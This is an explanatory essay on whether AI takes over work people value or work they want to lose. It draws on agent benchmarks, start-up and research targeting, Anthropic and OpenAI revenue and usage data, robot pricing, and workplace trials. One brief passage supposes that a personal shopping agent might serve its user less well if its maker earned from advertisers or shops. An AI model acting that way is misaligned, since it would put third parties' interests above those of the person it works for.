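The audit doesn't show a similar tilt towards art. All the job families outside the table, including the arts, have fewer examples combined than computing does. The audit also covers only agents, so it leaves out tests in which a model produces a picture or a paragraph in one go, which is how many people use AI for art and writing. Researchers may still have put great effort into image generators, but the audit provides no evidence that benchmarks led them to do so. The abundance of captioned pictures online remains a better explanation of DALL·E.

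Agents' abilities don't closely match the number of benchmarks for each kind of work either. Wang and colleagues measured how many steps a task could have before agents stopped completing it reliably. Success in software fell sharply as tasks got longer, even though programming has many benchmarks, while agents could work more independently on design. The comparison is rough because different benchmarks tested different agents, but it suggests that something besides the number of benchmarks makes design comparatively easy for agents.

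### What researchers write papers about

Research papers show more directly where research effort goes. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match papers about AI agents to the tasks in WORKBank. The papers tended to match tasks that workers want to hand over and AI can't yet do well. We would expect the opposite if researchers were targeting the work people most want to keep.

The papers were still mostly about computing. The three tasks with the most matches were applying theoretical expertise to create new technology (1,169 papers), analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions (1,132), and revising or repairing existing programs (1,109). O\*NET lists the first two under computer and information research scientists, and both describe AI researchers' own work. Almost any paper about a new agent could match them, so these counts may partly reflect the fact that AI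 researchers wrote the papers. The third task's count is better evidence of a focus on programming.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with 3,516 newer papers, from April 2025 to March 2026. Among 35 occupations in which workers were keen to hand over tasks, those where AI scored worse had slightly more papers, but the correlation (−0.15) was too weak to distinguish from chance with so few occupations. Computer and information research scientists were among the 35, so some of the concentration on computing may come from researchers trying to automate the parts of their own jobs that they would happily give up, rather than work that programmers love.

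### Two ways to test paid office work

Most benchmarks use problems invented or adapted for testing. In OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, models instead produce ordinary professional work, such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's version with one by an experienced professional, and a model's score is the share of tasks on which it wins or draws. Wang and colleagues found that GDPval covered a wider range of work than almost any other benchmark, even though they used only its 220 public tasks.

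OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks for their economic value, and Li and colleagues argue that this criterion picks out the wrong part of a job. For reporters, GDPval includes editing a story from a ready-made packet of sources. The reporters in WORKBank most wanted to hand over checking facts against reference material, so JobBench has an agent compare several years of water-quality records with government guidance. Li and colleagues picked this example to make their case, but it shows that two benchmarks for the same occupation can direct developers to quite different tasks. Here, editing the story is much closer to what a writer might want to keep.

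In May 2026, the best system on JobBench, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% overall. It scored highest on tasks from arts and media jobs, at 64.2%, as did most of the other systems. Workers in arts and media want to give up these tasks, so the result is some evidence against the view that AI does the creative work and leaves people the tedious work. However, the result rests on few tasks, because these scores come from JobBench's harder set, which has only 65 tasks across all occupations.

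### Whole freelance projects

An agent that can edit a story may still be unable to do everything a client pays for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include architecture, product design, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, although a few cost more than $10,000.

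The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Tech Brew (2025) reports that this agent, from Manus, earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available (1.2%), so the projects it completed paid less than average. Common failures included empty or corrupt files and incomplete work. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

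In 2025, AI agents could hardly ever finish a commission, even though image generators were already producing impressive pictures. This result counts against the view that AI is best at creative work. By late 2026, agents had improved enough that illustrators could take much less comfort from it, though the best system still failed on more than half the projects.

The Remote Labor Index contains more design and production work than most agent benchmarks, partly because its makers had to exclude physical work, projects that required talking to a client, and anything evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming. Many of the remaining projects produce something visual. Most of the index's projects are private, so the audit by Wang and colleagues included only nine of them and gives almost no weight to a benchmark that covers a good deal of creative work.

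### Housework as a benchmark

BEHAVIOR-1K, which tests simulated robots on everyday activities, was one of only two benchmarks of physical work in the audit and contributed 50 tasks. Wang and colleagues had trouble finding others they could use because many robot benchmarks test single movements such as grasping or pushing, and some show the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing it in words. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how much effort goes into robots. The comparison with employment also gives unpaid housework no weight, so benchmarks could match jobs perfectly and still leave out chores such as Maciejewska's laundry.

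BEHAVIOR-1K appeared in 2023, and three years later household robots still struggled with ordinary chores. A benchmark built around people's wishes wasn't enough to solve this problem quickly while robots lacked data, though progress might have been slower without it.

### Has a new benchmark changed where effort goes?

The clearest effect so far is on other benchmarks. *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of 406 office tasks in eight professional fields, describes its design as inspired by GDPval. Other benchmarks are filling some of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found. APEX-Agents, which is used in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), has 160 tasks each in law, investment banking and management consulting. The whole audit contained only about 58 legal examples.

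Cost may have held such tests back. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) note in *Self-Building Benchmarks* that tests of real work are expensive to build and update. They had language models write and mark practical exams for jobs in management, finance and computing. Such exams could cheaply extend benchmarks to neglected office work, but they would probably work less well for tasks that are harder for a model to describe and mark, such as calming an angry customer.

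There is much less evidence that benchmarks have redirected model development. Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, two models OpenAI released in early 2026, the GDPval score rose from 70.9% to 83.0% and the JobBench score rose from 33.7% to 38.9%. The larger percentage-point gain on GDPval might mean that OpenAI was working towards its own benchmark, but JobBench is harder and both scores grew by about a sixth, so the difference could mean nothing.

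The jump on the Remote Labor Index is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic published its score on the index at a launch, so it does follow the index, but its models were improving at many other things in the same months. Showing that the index itself caused some of the improvement would require evidence that agents improved faster on the kinds of freelance work it tests than on similar work that no benchmark covers.

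## Who pays for AI and what they pay for

A developer earns nothing from a good benchmark score until somebody buys the model. At work the buyer is usually an employer, who gains from an AI tool by paying less in wages or by getting more done. Whether the staff enjoyed the task matters to the employer only if it affects wages or output.

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced reports for managers on what their AI spending buys. *What Anthropic's AI spending reports mean for you* (Owen, 2026) explains that managers can look up a team's output and spending for any period they pick, along with the points at which its work went wrong. The reports draw partly on employee surveys, so managers may learn some of what staff feel, but the main figures are output and cost.

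### A designer and a claims clerk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer employs one person to design brochures and another to type up claim forms. Each works 2,000 hours a year. The designer likes her work and earns $50 an hour, while the clerk dislikes his and earns $20. A software company could build a tool to do all of the designer's job or one to do all of the clerk's, and the two tools would cost the same to build and run.

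The insurer would pay no more for a tool than the tool saves. Counting only wages, the design tool saves $100,000 a year and the forms tool saves $40,000. If the same number of companies need each tool, the seller builds the design tool, no matter how much the clerk hates his job.

The clerk's dislike of the work costs the insurer money if clerks keep leaving. Suppose the insurer spends $8,000 every year to replace its clerk and $20,000 every ten years, or $2,000 a year, to replace its designer. Clerks might also win a compensating differential, which is higher pay for unpleasant work, here an extra $5 an hour for putting up with tedium.

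| What the insurer saves in a year | Design tool | Forms tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Wages and the cost of replacing staff | $102,000 | $48,000 |
| The same, if tedium adds $5 an hour to the clerk's pay | $102,000 | $58,000 |

The assumptions in the last row favor the forms tool, because a better-paid clerk would probably stay longer. Even so, the design tool is worth far more. Turnover alone would close the gap only if the insurer had to replace its clerk almost eight times a year, and a pay premium alone would do so only if it added $30 an hour to a $20 wage.

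Dislike matters more when the two jobs pay about the same. If the designer earned $25 an hour, the design tool would save $52,000, and the extra pay for tedium would make the forms tool the better product.

More often, a tool that automates drudgery is the better business because it has more customers. Nearly every company has forms to fill in, but far fewer employ a designer. With turnover included but no pay premium, the seller does better with the forms tool once it has a little over twice as many customers as the design tool. Sellers should therefore target large wage bills, whether those come from a few well-paid people or many badly paid ones, and whether or not those people like their work.

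### What the 41% figure means

Shao and colleagues studied what new companies are trying to automate by looking at those backed by Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in very young start-ups. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to match each company's description on the programme's website to tasks in WORKBank. The two zones where workers were less willing to hand over the work accounted for 41.0% of the matches.

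Shao and colleagues list this figure first among the findings on their project's website, as evidence of "critical mismatches". But those two zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks in WORKBank, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would have landed there slightly more often. On its own, the figure doesn't show that investors are seeking out work people love.

The paper also reports no significant difference between the four zones in the average number of companies per task. These start-ups therefore seem indifferent to workers' wishes, as the insurer example would lead us to expect. Shao and colleagues take the even spread as a reason to steer more investment towards tasks that workers want to lose. That is reasonable, but it's a different complaint from the one that AI companies are drawn to tasks workers value. An even spread still means that some start-ups are trying to automate tasks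 workers want to keep.

The companies did cluster by occupation. The five occupations with the most matches were computer systems managers, programmers, systems engineers, software testers and business intelligence analysts. Founders of software companies know this work well, and it suits current AI, so they may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to how much programmers enjoy programming.

I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, and neither should anyone who quotes them.

 

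Y Combinator is one programme with its own preferences, and counting companies gives a start-up with ten customers the same weight as one with ten thousand. A language model matched companies to tasks from a few lines of marketing, and one company could match several tasks. WORKBank also leaves out physical work, so a company building a laundry robot had no suitable task to match. Finding no significant difference can also mean that the data were too noisy to reveal a small one.

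### Programming pays best, at least at Anthropic

Revenue, unlike company descriptions, shows what customers will pay for. Few AI developers publish much about their revenue, but Anthropic had to when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*).

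About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, according to 华尔街见闻's calculation from the filing in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). The other 20% came from individual and business subscriptions. When customers pay by usage, an agent that spends an hour writing and testing a program earns Anthropic much more than a chatbot that answers a question in ten seconds.

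In the third quarter, business users who didn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. This compares the heaviest programmers with average office users, so it exaggerates the usual gap. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) gives that figure for programmers at large companies, up from about $6 some months earlier. Over 20 working days, $13 a day comes to $260 a month, roughly three and a half times what the office users spend.

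High pay helps explain why employers accept such bills. If a programmer costs $50 an hour, a tool that costs $13 a day pays for itself by saving 16 minutes a day. For a clerk on $20 an hour, it would have to save 39 minutes. But pay can't be the whole explanation, since American managers as a group earn more than twice as much as computing workers do. Programming also has many examples to learn from and results that are easy to check, so AI became good enough to sell there early. Those sales can then fund more improvement in the same field, a form of path dependence.

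Anthropic says in the filing that it organises its research priorities and product plans around business use, according to 华尔街见闻. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic would want models that program well even if nobody else paid for them.

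The line between buyer and worker is less clear in programming than in the insurer's office. Claude spread largely through software developers and other individuals who started using it themselves and then pressed their employers to buy it. So in programming, where Anthropic appears to earn the most per user, many workers wanted the tool before their employers did. We can't tell from revenue whether they wanted to give up programming or only the parts they found tedious.

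Office work may be catching up with coding. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in preview in January 2026, reads files and works through tasks across several programs. In its early months, people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage, according to the company's filing, quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and doesn't disclose what share of its revenue comes from programming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. The same chips can run a model that writes poems or one that reconciles receipts, so most of this capacity could still be shifted from one kind of work to another as demand changes.

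### The price of a robot in the kitchen

Once a company has written an invoicing program, another copy costs it almost nothing. AI is a little different because the model uses computing every time it runs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, according to 华尔街见闻. But a company selling AI can serve a new customer within minutes, and a better model can cut the cost for all customers. Anthropic says that moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by about 40%.

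A robot maker has to build another machine for each household. The Chinese column *机器人进家门？价格不能超过冰箱* ("Robots in the home? The price can't exceed a fridge's") (师天浩观察, 2026) reports that a humanoid costs around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) to make. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) lists the home robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month.

The column also describes a survey of more than a thousand American consumers by the consulting firm Altman Solon. Of these, 69% wouldn't pay more than $5,000 for a household robot, and 25% wouldn't buy one at any price. Just over half expected one to save them at most six hours a week, and 61% would pay no more than $14 for each hour saved. Six hours a week at $14 comes to about $4,400 a year.

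The column concludes that NEO costs four times too much because it compares the purchase price with the value of the time saved in a single year. A robot that saved six hours every week would pay back its $20,000 price in a little over four and a half years, if it lasted that long without expensive repairs. But today's robots fail too often to save nearly that much time without help. Renting NEO for $499 a month costs about $1,600 a year more than saving six hours a week would be worth.

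A robot's mistakes in a home also cost more than an AI's mistakes on a screen. An illustrator can delete a bad picture, but robots scratched a wardrobe and a washing machine and pulled off door handles at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the first to include household tasks. A maker that sells thousands of robots has to repair them and take responsibility for the damage they do, and perhaps for an injured child. If a robot needs remote help, the maker also has to pay the person who gives it.

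NEO nevertheless drew 10,000 orders in five days in October 2025. According to the column, deliveries have since slipped to early 2027, although Hale describes the robot as already shipping to American homes. The orders suggest a market among people who can afford $20,000, even if most people in the survey couldn't or wouldn't pay that much.

Factories are much better customers for robots than households are. At a Siemens plant in Nanjing, robots from the Chinese company Galbot move 23-kilogram boxes, one every two minutes, with a success rate above 94%. People used to earn a wage for heavy, repetitive work like this. At a BMW plant, each of Figure's newest robots runs for about 16 hours a day, or 4,000 hours over 250 days a year. A household might hope to save roughly 300 hours a year, so an expensive robot is far easier to justify in a factory, where it works about thirteen times as long.

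Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Most humanoids are still used for research or display, or are in early use in factories and warehouses. So companies do invest in automating physical drudgery, but they start with work that employers already pay people to do.

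### Chores that somebody pays to lose

Tedious tasks in well-paid jobs are attractive targets for AI, because an employer pays as much for an hour of them as for an hour of any other work. Many doctors resent typing up notes, and companies such as Microsoft and Abridge sell hospitals software that drafts the note from audio of the consultation. If a doctor costs $120 an hour and spends five hours a week on notes, a tool that halves the time frees $300 worth of the doctor's time a week. The hospital and the doctor can both want that tool, though they may disagree about whether the doctor should spend the saved time at home or with more patients.

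Customer service is a more mixed case. Rijo gives a retailer's customer service bot as a typical example of what businesses build on Claude. Some of the work is repetitive, such as answering questions about late parcels, and a company that automates it saves wages. But the company saves those wages whether or not its staff wanted to give up the work, and ticket agents in WORKBank wanted to keep tracing lost baggage.

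People who pay for personal agents are often handing off their own chores. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026, at the same event where it introduced a $500 monthly plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. By December, they were available to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

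Most people in the robot survey would pay no more than $14 an hour. At that rate, a $20-a-month agent is worth its price if it saves its user just under an hour and a half a month, while a rented NEO would have to save more than eight hours a week. People may value an hour of email differently from an hour of washing-up, but the price difference is so large that this hardly matters. It largely explains why companies sell help with email before help with washing-up.

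*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Dots compete with Muse, an agent from Meta. The rivalry shows that two of the largest AI companies now think ordinary errands are worth competing over, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry has no interest in them. It doesn't show that either agent does the chores well or that many people will pay for one.

Users of these agents give up some privacy in addition to the subscription fee. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that the agents can get into a user's email, logins and calendar. Who pays may also matter, because an agent that shops for its user could serve her less well if its maker earned money from advertisers or shops. She would no longer be the only customer.

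### People who just want a picture

Maciejewska's complaint is about people who make art, but far more people want pictures than can draw them. Suppose a café owner wants a drawing of a cake for his menu. It is worth $15 to him, and an illustrator would charge $200, so he would never hire one. With AI he can get the drawing anyway, and the illustrator loses nothing.

The case is different when a publisher who used to pay an illustrator $1,500 for a cover switches to an image generator. If the new cover is just as good, the publisher gains about $1,500. The illustrator loses her fee, but she may find duller work that pays $1,000 for the same time. She would then be $500 worse off and would also lose the pleasure of painting the cover. Counted in money, the switch does more harm than good only if that pleasure was worth more than $1,000 to her. If she can't find other work, a much smaller amount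 would be enough.

The café owner's wish for a picture is as much a preference as the illustrator's wish to paint one, and there is no obvious reason to count only hers. But the market reflects his preference and the publisher's while leaving out most of hers. A developer can't tell the café owner's use from the publisher's by looking at its accounts either, because both may be paying for the same subscription. Measuring how much work illustrators lose to cheap pictures would require knowing how many of those pictures replace a commission.

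## What AI takes over in practice and how people experience it

Records of AI use can't show which pictures replace a paid commission, but they are slightly more informative about writing. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used classifiers to sort samples of conversations with its model Claude by what Claude produced and what the user wanted it for. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were for personal use, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Another 13% were for work, mainly short-video scripts, screenplays and speeches.

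Someone who asks Claude for fan fiction was never going to pay a novelist to write it, but people who write for businesses have more to worry about. Around 80% of the conversations that produced marketing copy, blog posts or articles were for work, and many writers earn their living from this kind of writing. Writing articles was also one of the tasks that editors in WORKBank least wanted to hand over to AI.

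### What people hand over

The most common outputs of work conversations with AI were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). It's hard to classify any of these as tasks people love or hate. Writing a report, for example, might be the part of the job an analyst likes best, or it might produce a document nobody reads.

Taxes are a clearer case, because Maciejewska named them as a chore she wanted AI to do. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. So people do turn to AI for this chore when it is due, although many may have gotten an answer about deductions rather than a finished return.

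OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages to ChatGPT into asking for information, having ChatGPT do something, and expressing a view without wanting anything back. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have it do something at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. Making, analysing and finding images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. This was the fastest-growing use, but it was still well behind practical guidance, writing and looking things up.

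These figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so they understate business and technical work. OpenAI (2026) lists content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among the work tasks that grew fastest in early 2026. Many people enjoy creating content, while many clinicians resent documentation, so growth in both doesn't suggest that users are giving up one kind of work and keeping the other.

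We also can't tell from a conversation about an article how much of the writing the person gave up. In Claude's chat window and in Cowork, the typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the typical session that produced one contained a single human instruction, though the requests were similar. People who go through many rounds may well still feel that the article is theirs. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, 52% of Claude conversations in November 2025 were augmentation, so working with Claude and delegating to it were about equally common even before agents spread.

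### Do the people who want automation use it?

Shao and colleagues compared WORKBank with Anthropic's records of Claude use from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. People often cite this as evidence that AI is going to the wrong workers.

The small share of Claude use from the ten occupations whose workers are eager for automation is weaker evidence than it looks. O\*NET lists 1,016 occupations, so any ten would account for about 1% of use if use were spread evenly across them. A better comparison would adjust for the number of people in each occupation, since some of the ten, such as tax preparers, employ few people. Claude's early users were also unusual. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of use in the two months studied, which left a smaller share for all other work.

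Anthropic assigns each conversation to the occupation that normally does the task, whatever the user's own job. If an illustrator asked Claude to prepare her invoices, the conversation would count towards billing clerks. A low share for clerical work therefore means that few people in any occupation were handing it over to Claude.

Anthropic's June 2026 report doesn't repeat the comparison, but several developments should have raised the 1.26% figure by an unknown amount. The computing share is now roughly 30%, although changes in Anthropic's products and methods make this hard to compare with the earlier number. Anthropic also reports that its newest users bring lower-wage tasks than early adopters did. Cowork, which Anthropic released a year after those records, suits clerical tasks much better than a chat window did.

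### What happened when researchers measured time

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports the largest trial of an AI office assistant, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, randomly chose which workers would get Microsoft's AI assistant in the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks workers did.

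For anyone who regards email as drudgery, this is close to what Maciejewska asked for. The assistant reduced a chore, left valued work roughly unchanged, and freed up some evening time. But it did not lead people to take on more interesting work, which was the reason most workers in WORKBank gave for wanting automation.

In an earlier study, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues found that an AI assistant shifted programmers toward their core work of coding. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had given its Copilot assistant free to maintainers of the most popular open-source projects. They compared developers just above the cut-off for free access with those just below it. With Copilot, coding's share of a developer's recorded activity rose by about 12% and project management's share fell by about 25%.

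A developer who loves coding and dislikes managing projects would welcome that, and it is the opposite of what the complaint predicts. However, GitHub's data records what developers did, not whether they enjoyed it. Copilot at the time mostly finished lines that a person had started typing. An agent that writes the whole program could easily have the reverse effect, leaving the developer to manage instead of code.

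Medical notes are perhaps the best test, since so many doctors want to be rid of them. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI note-taking tools or to neither. One tool, Nabla, cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had neither. The other, from Microsoft, made no clear difference. For a doctor who spends five hours a week on notes, a 9.5% cut saves less than half an hour, which one extra patient could use up. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the saving may be larger in the visits where they do use them.

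The effect on how doctors felt may matter more than the time saved. In a separate randomised trial with 66 clinicians (*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, 2025), Afshar and colleagues found that a note-taking tool reduced exhaustion and detachment from work. It did not clearly improve professional fulfilment, which is plausible for a tool that removes something unpleasant without adding anything people like. All of these trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably save more time.

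### Who gets the saved hours

In Anthropic's survey accompanying the June 2026 index, 86% of Claude users said AI had made them faster at work. What happens to the time saved depends heavily on the employer. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude and heard about few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring.

Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) also reports that, among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend their ten spare hours a week walking their dogs.

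The interviews aren't a representative sample, and the 1% could be too low because people who hide free time from their boss may also hide it from a researcher. Still, employees have a good reason to hide free time if they think their employer would fill it with more work, and the example suggests that some do hide it.

Time diaries point to longer working days across the economy. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used a US government survey in which people record everything they did the previous day. The sample covered 124,385 people outside the technology industry from 2004 to 2023. The researchers estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, work hours rose by 3.75 hours a week more in a fairly exposed occupation (the 75th percentile) than in a fairly unexposed one (the 25th percentile), or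 about 32 minutes a day. The leisure people lost was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, rather than screen time.

This effect is surprisingly large for a year in which most people were only beginning to try ChatGPT, which is a reason for some suspicion. People in exposed occupations don't necessarily use AI, and these occupations also differed in other ways, such as how their workers returned to the office after the pandemic. But Jiang and colleagues found a stronger effect in regions where people searched more for AI on Google, which makes a coincidence less likely.

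Their result seems to contradict that of Dillon and colleagues, whose office workers did less overtime, but both could be right. When a trial gives some staff an assistant for six months, managers have little reason to change what they expect from everyone. If a whole industry gets faster, though, competitors and customers start to expect more. Jiang and colleagues found longer hours especially where workers had few other employers to choose from and where firms faced stiff competition. Workers in those conditions are least able to insist on keeping the time they save.

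### New chores

Some of the saved time goes on work that AI creates. Huxiu reports that interviewees told Anthropic about "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that a heavy user sends to colleagues. One IT team received seven pages of instructions. Such a message might take seconds to produce and more than ten minutes to understand, so six recipients would together spend over an hour on it. One fed-up colleague refused, in a group chat, to read the senders' AI emails.

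Anthropic's staff show where this could lead. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the week. Staff have responded with what the company calls "meta-work", building tools to track the agents and supervising what they do.

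Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions happen because an agent is waiting for a person. The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and meetings are rarely why people choose a career. But Anthropic uses AI far more than ordinary companies do, and its fast growth might have increased meetings anyway.

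Whether supervising AI feels like drudgery depends a lot on the person. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, expect programmers to spend their time working out what the problem is, guiding the overall design and editing what agents produce. Someone who likes deciding what to build could find this the best part of the job, but someone who became a programmer to solve small puzzles herself might not want it, even if the role is more senior.

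Getting rid of drudgery can also remove work that beginners learn from. AI can now draft some legal documents. Junior lawyers often found this task tedious, but they learned from it what a good document looks like. Huxiu describes law firms that have juniors review AI drafts with senior lawyers so that they still develop judgement. This takes some of the senior lawyers' time, and it isn't yet clear that juniors learn as much from reviewing as they did from drafting.

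### Does the work mean less?

If AI does the creative part of the work, the rest may come to feel less worthwhile to the people who do it. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested this in national samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in *When AI Does the Work*.

Participants read that many people don't drink enough water, and agreed to help choose a slogan for a campaign about it. They rated how meaningful this task was, on average about 5 out of 7. Everyone then saw the same three slogans. Half read that a marketing professional had written them, and half read that AI software had. All participants then judged how creative and persuasive the slogans were, rated the meaning of the task again, and could suggest a slogan of their own.

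The AI label lowered the meaning people found in the task by 0.07 standard deviations, which is a tiny effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the "human" slogans would have the more favourable change in meaning about 52 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect.

The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of all participants suggested a slogan, and they were 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%, less likely to do so after reading slogans with the AI label than after reading the same slogans with the human label. Yet participants thought the "AI" slogans were worse, which might have given them more reason to offer something better.

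It's less certain that the effect on effort holds everywhere. The researchers' Brookings summary, *When people think AI did the creative work*, describes the results as similar in the two countries, but their paper attributes the fall in effort mainly to the Dutch sample. Nikolova and colleagues also mention an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people work harder on a later reading task. Continuing to read and volunteering an idea are different kinds of effort, so that result doesn't contradict the Dutch one, but it is a good reason to wait for more experiments.

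The slogan experiment also doesn't quite test the complaint, because AI took nothing from participants, who were never going to write the campaign themselves. It does put them in the position of someone whose job has become judging AI's work. Any loss of meaning for that person would probably build up over months, and a ten-minute survey couldn't detect it.

Zhang and Amos (2026) tested the complaint more directly by asking people to imagine a job in which AI did the creative part. Participants saw such work as less meaningful, largely because it offered less freedom and less chance to use their skills. Nikolova and colleagues, who describe the study, note that such imagined scenarios have produced stronger reactions than their own experiment did, although the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. People may imagine the loss vividly and forget that they would get used to it. They can also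 get used to the benefits. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, access to ChatGPT made people more satisfied with their jobs, but the improvement was gone two weeks later.

Studies of whole populations find very little relation between AI and well-being. Giuntella and colleagues, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, found that an occupation's exposure to AI was generally unrelated to satisfaction with work or life, though people who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower well-being. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues found no relation between how much people used AI and their job satisfaction, and heavier users were a little more engaged in their work.

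Some people could still be losing work they love despite these null results. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.2% of all working hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, AI was involved in roughly 12% of their time, or just under five hours of a 40-hour week. Even a strong dislike of those hours might barely change someone's rating of the whole job. An average can also hide opposite changes, for example if a copywriter becomes much less happy at work and an accountant much happier.

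In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who most often handed over whole tasks were more likely than others to expect AI to improve the meaning of their work, their pay and their job security over the next year. When asked to imagine the economy in ten years, just over half of all respondents hoped AI would take over tedious work, and a slightly larger group hoped to work alongside it on things that feel meaningful. But it isn't surprising that people who choose to delegate a lot are happy about it, and those who hated working with Claude had probably stopped using it. Only 12% of the sample were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

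### A paper that cannot be used

For a while, the best-known evidence on this question was a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described more than a thousand materials scientists whose laboratory had introduced an AI tool. The tool supposedly took over much of the work of thinking up new materials, leaving the scientists to test its suggestions. According to the paper, they discovered far more materials, and 82% became less satisfied with their work.

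"Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" closely matched the complaint that AI takes over the tasks people least want to give up, and journalists and economists cited it widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or research and asked for the paper to be removed from public circulation. Its numbers therefore aren't evidence for or against the complaint, including in articles that still repeat them without mentioning the announcement.

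Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually brought the idea themselves and asked for criticism or improvements. So scientists do share some of the work of having ideas with ChatGPT, but mainly while they are still looking for a direction, when suggestions are easy to reject.

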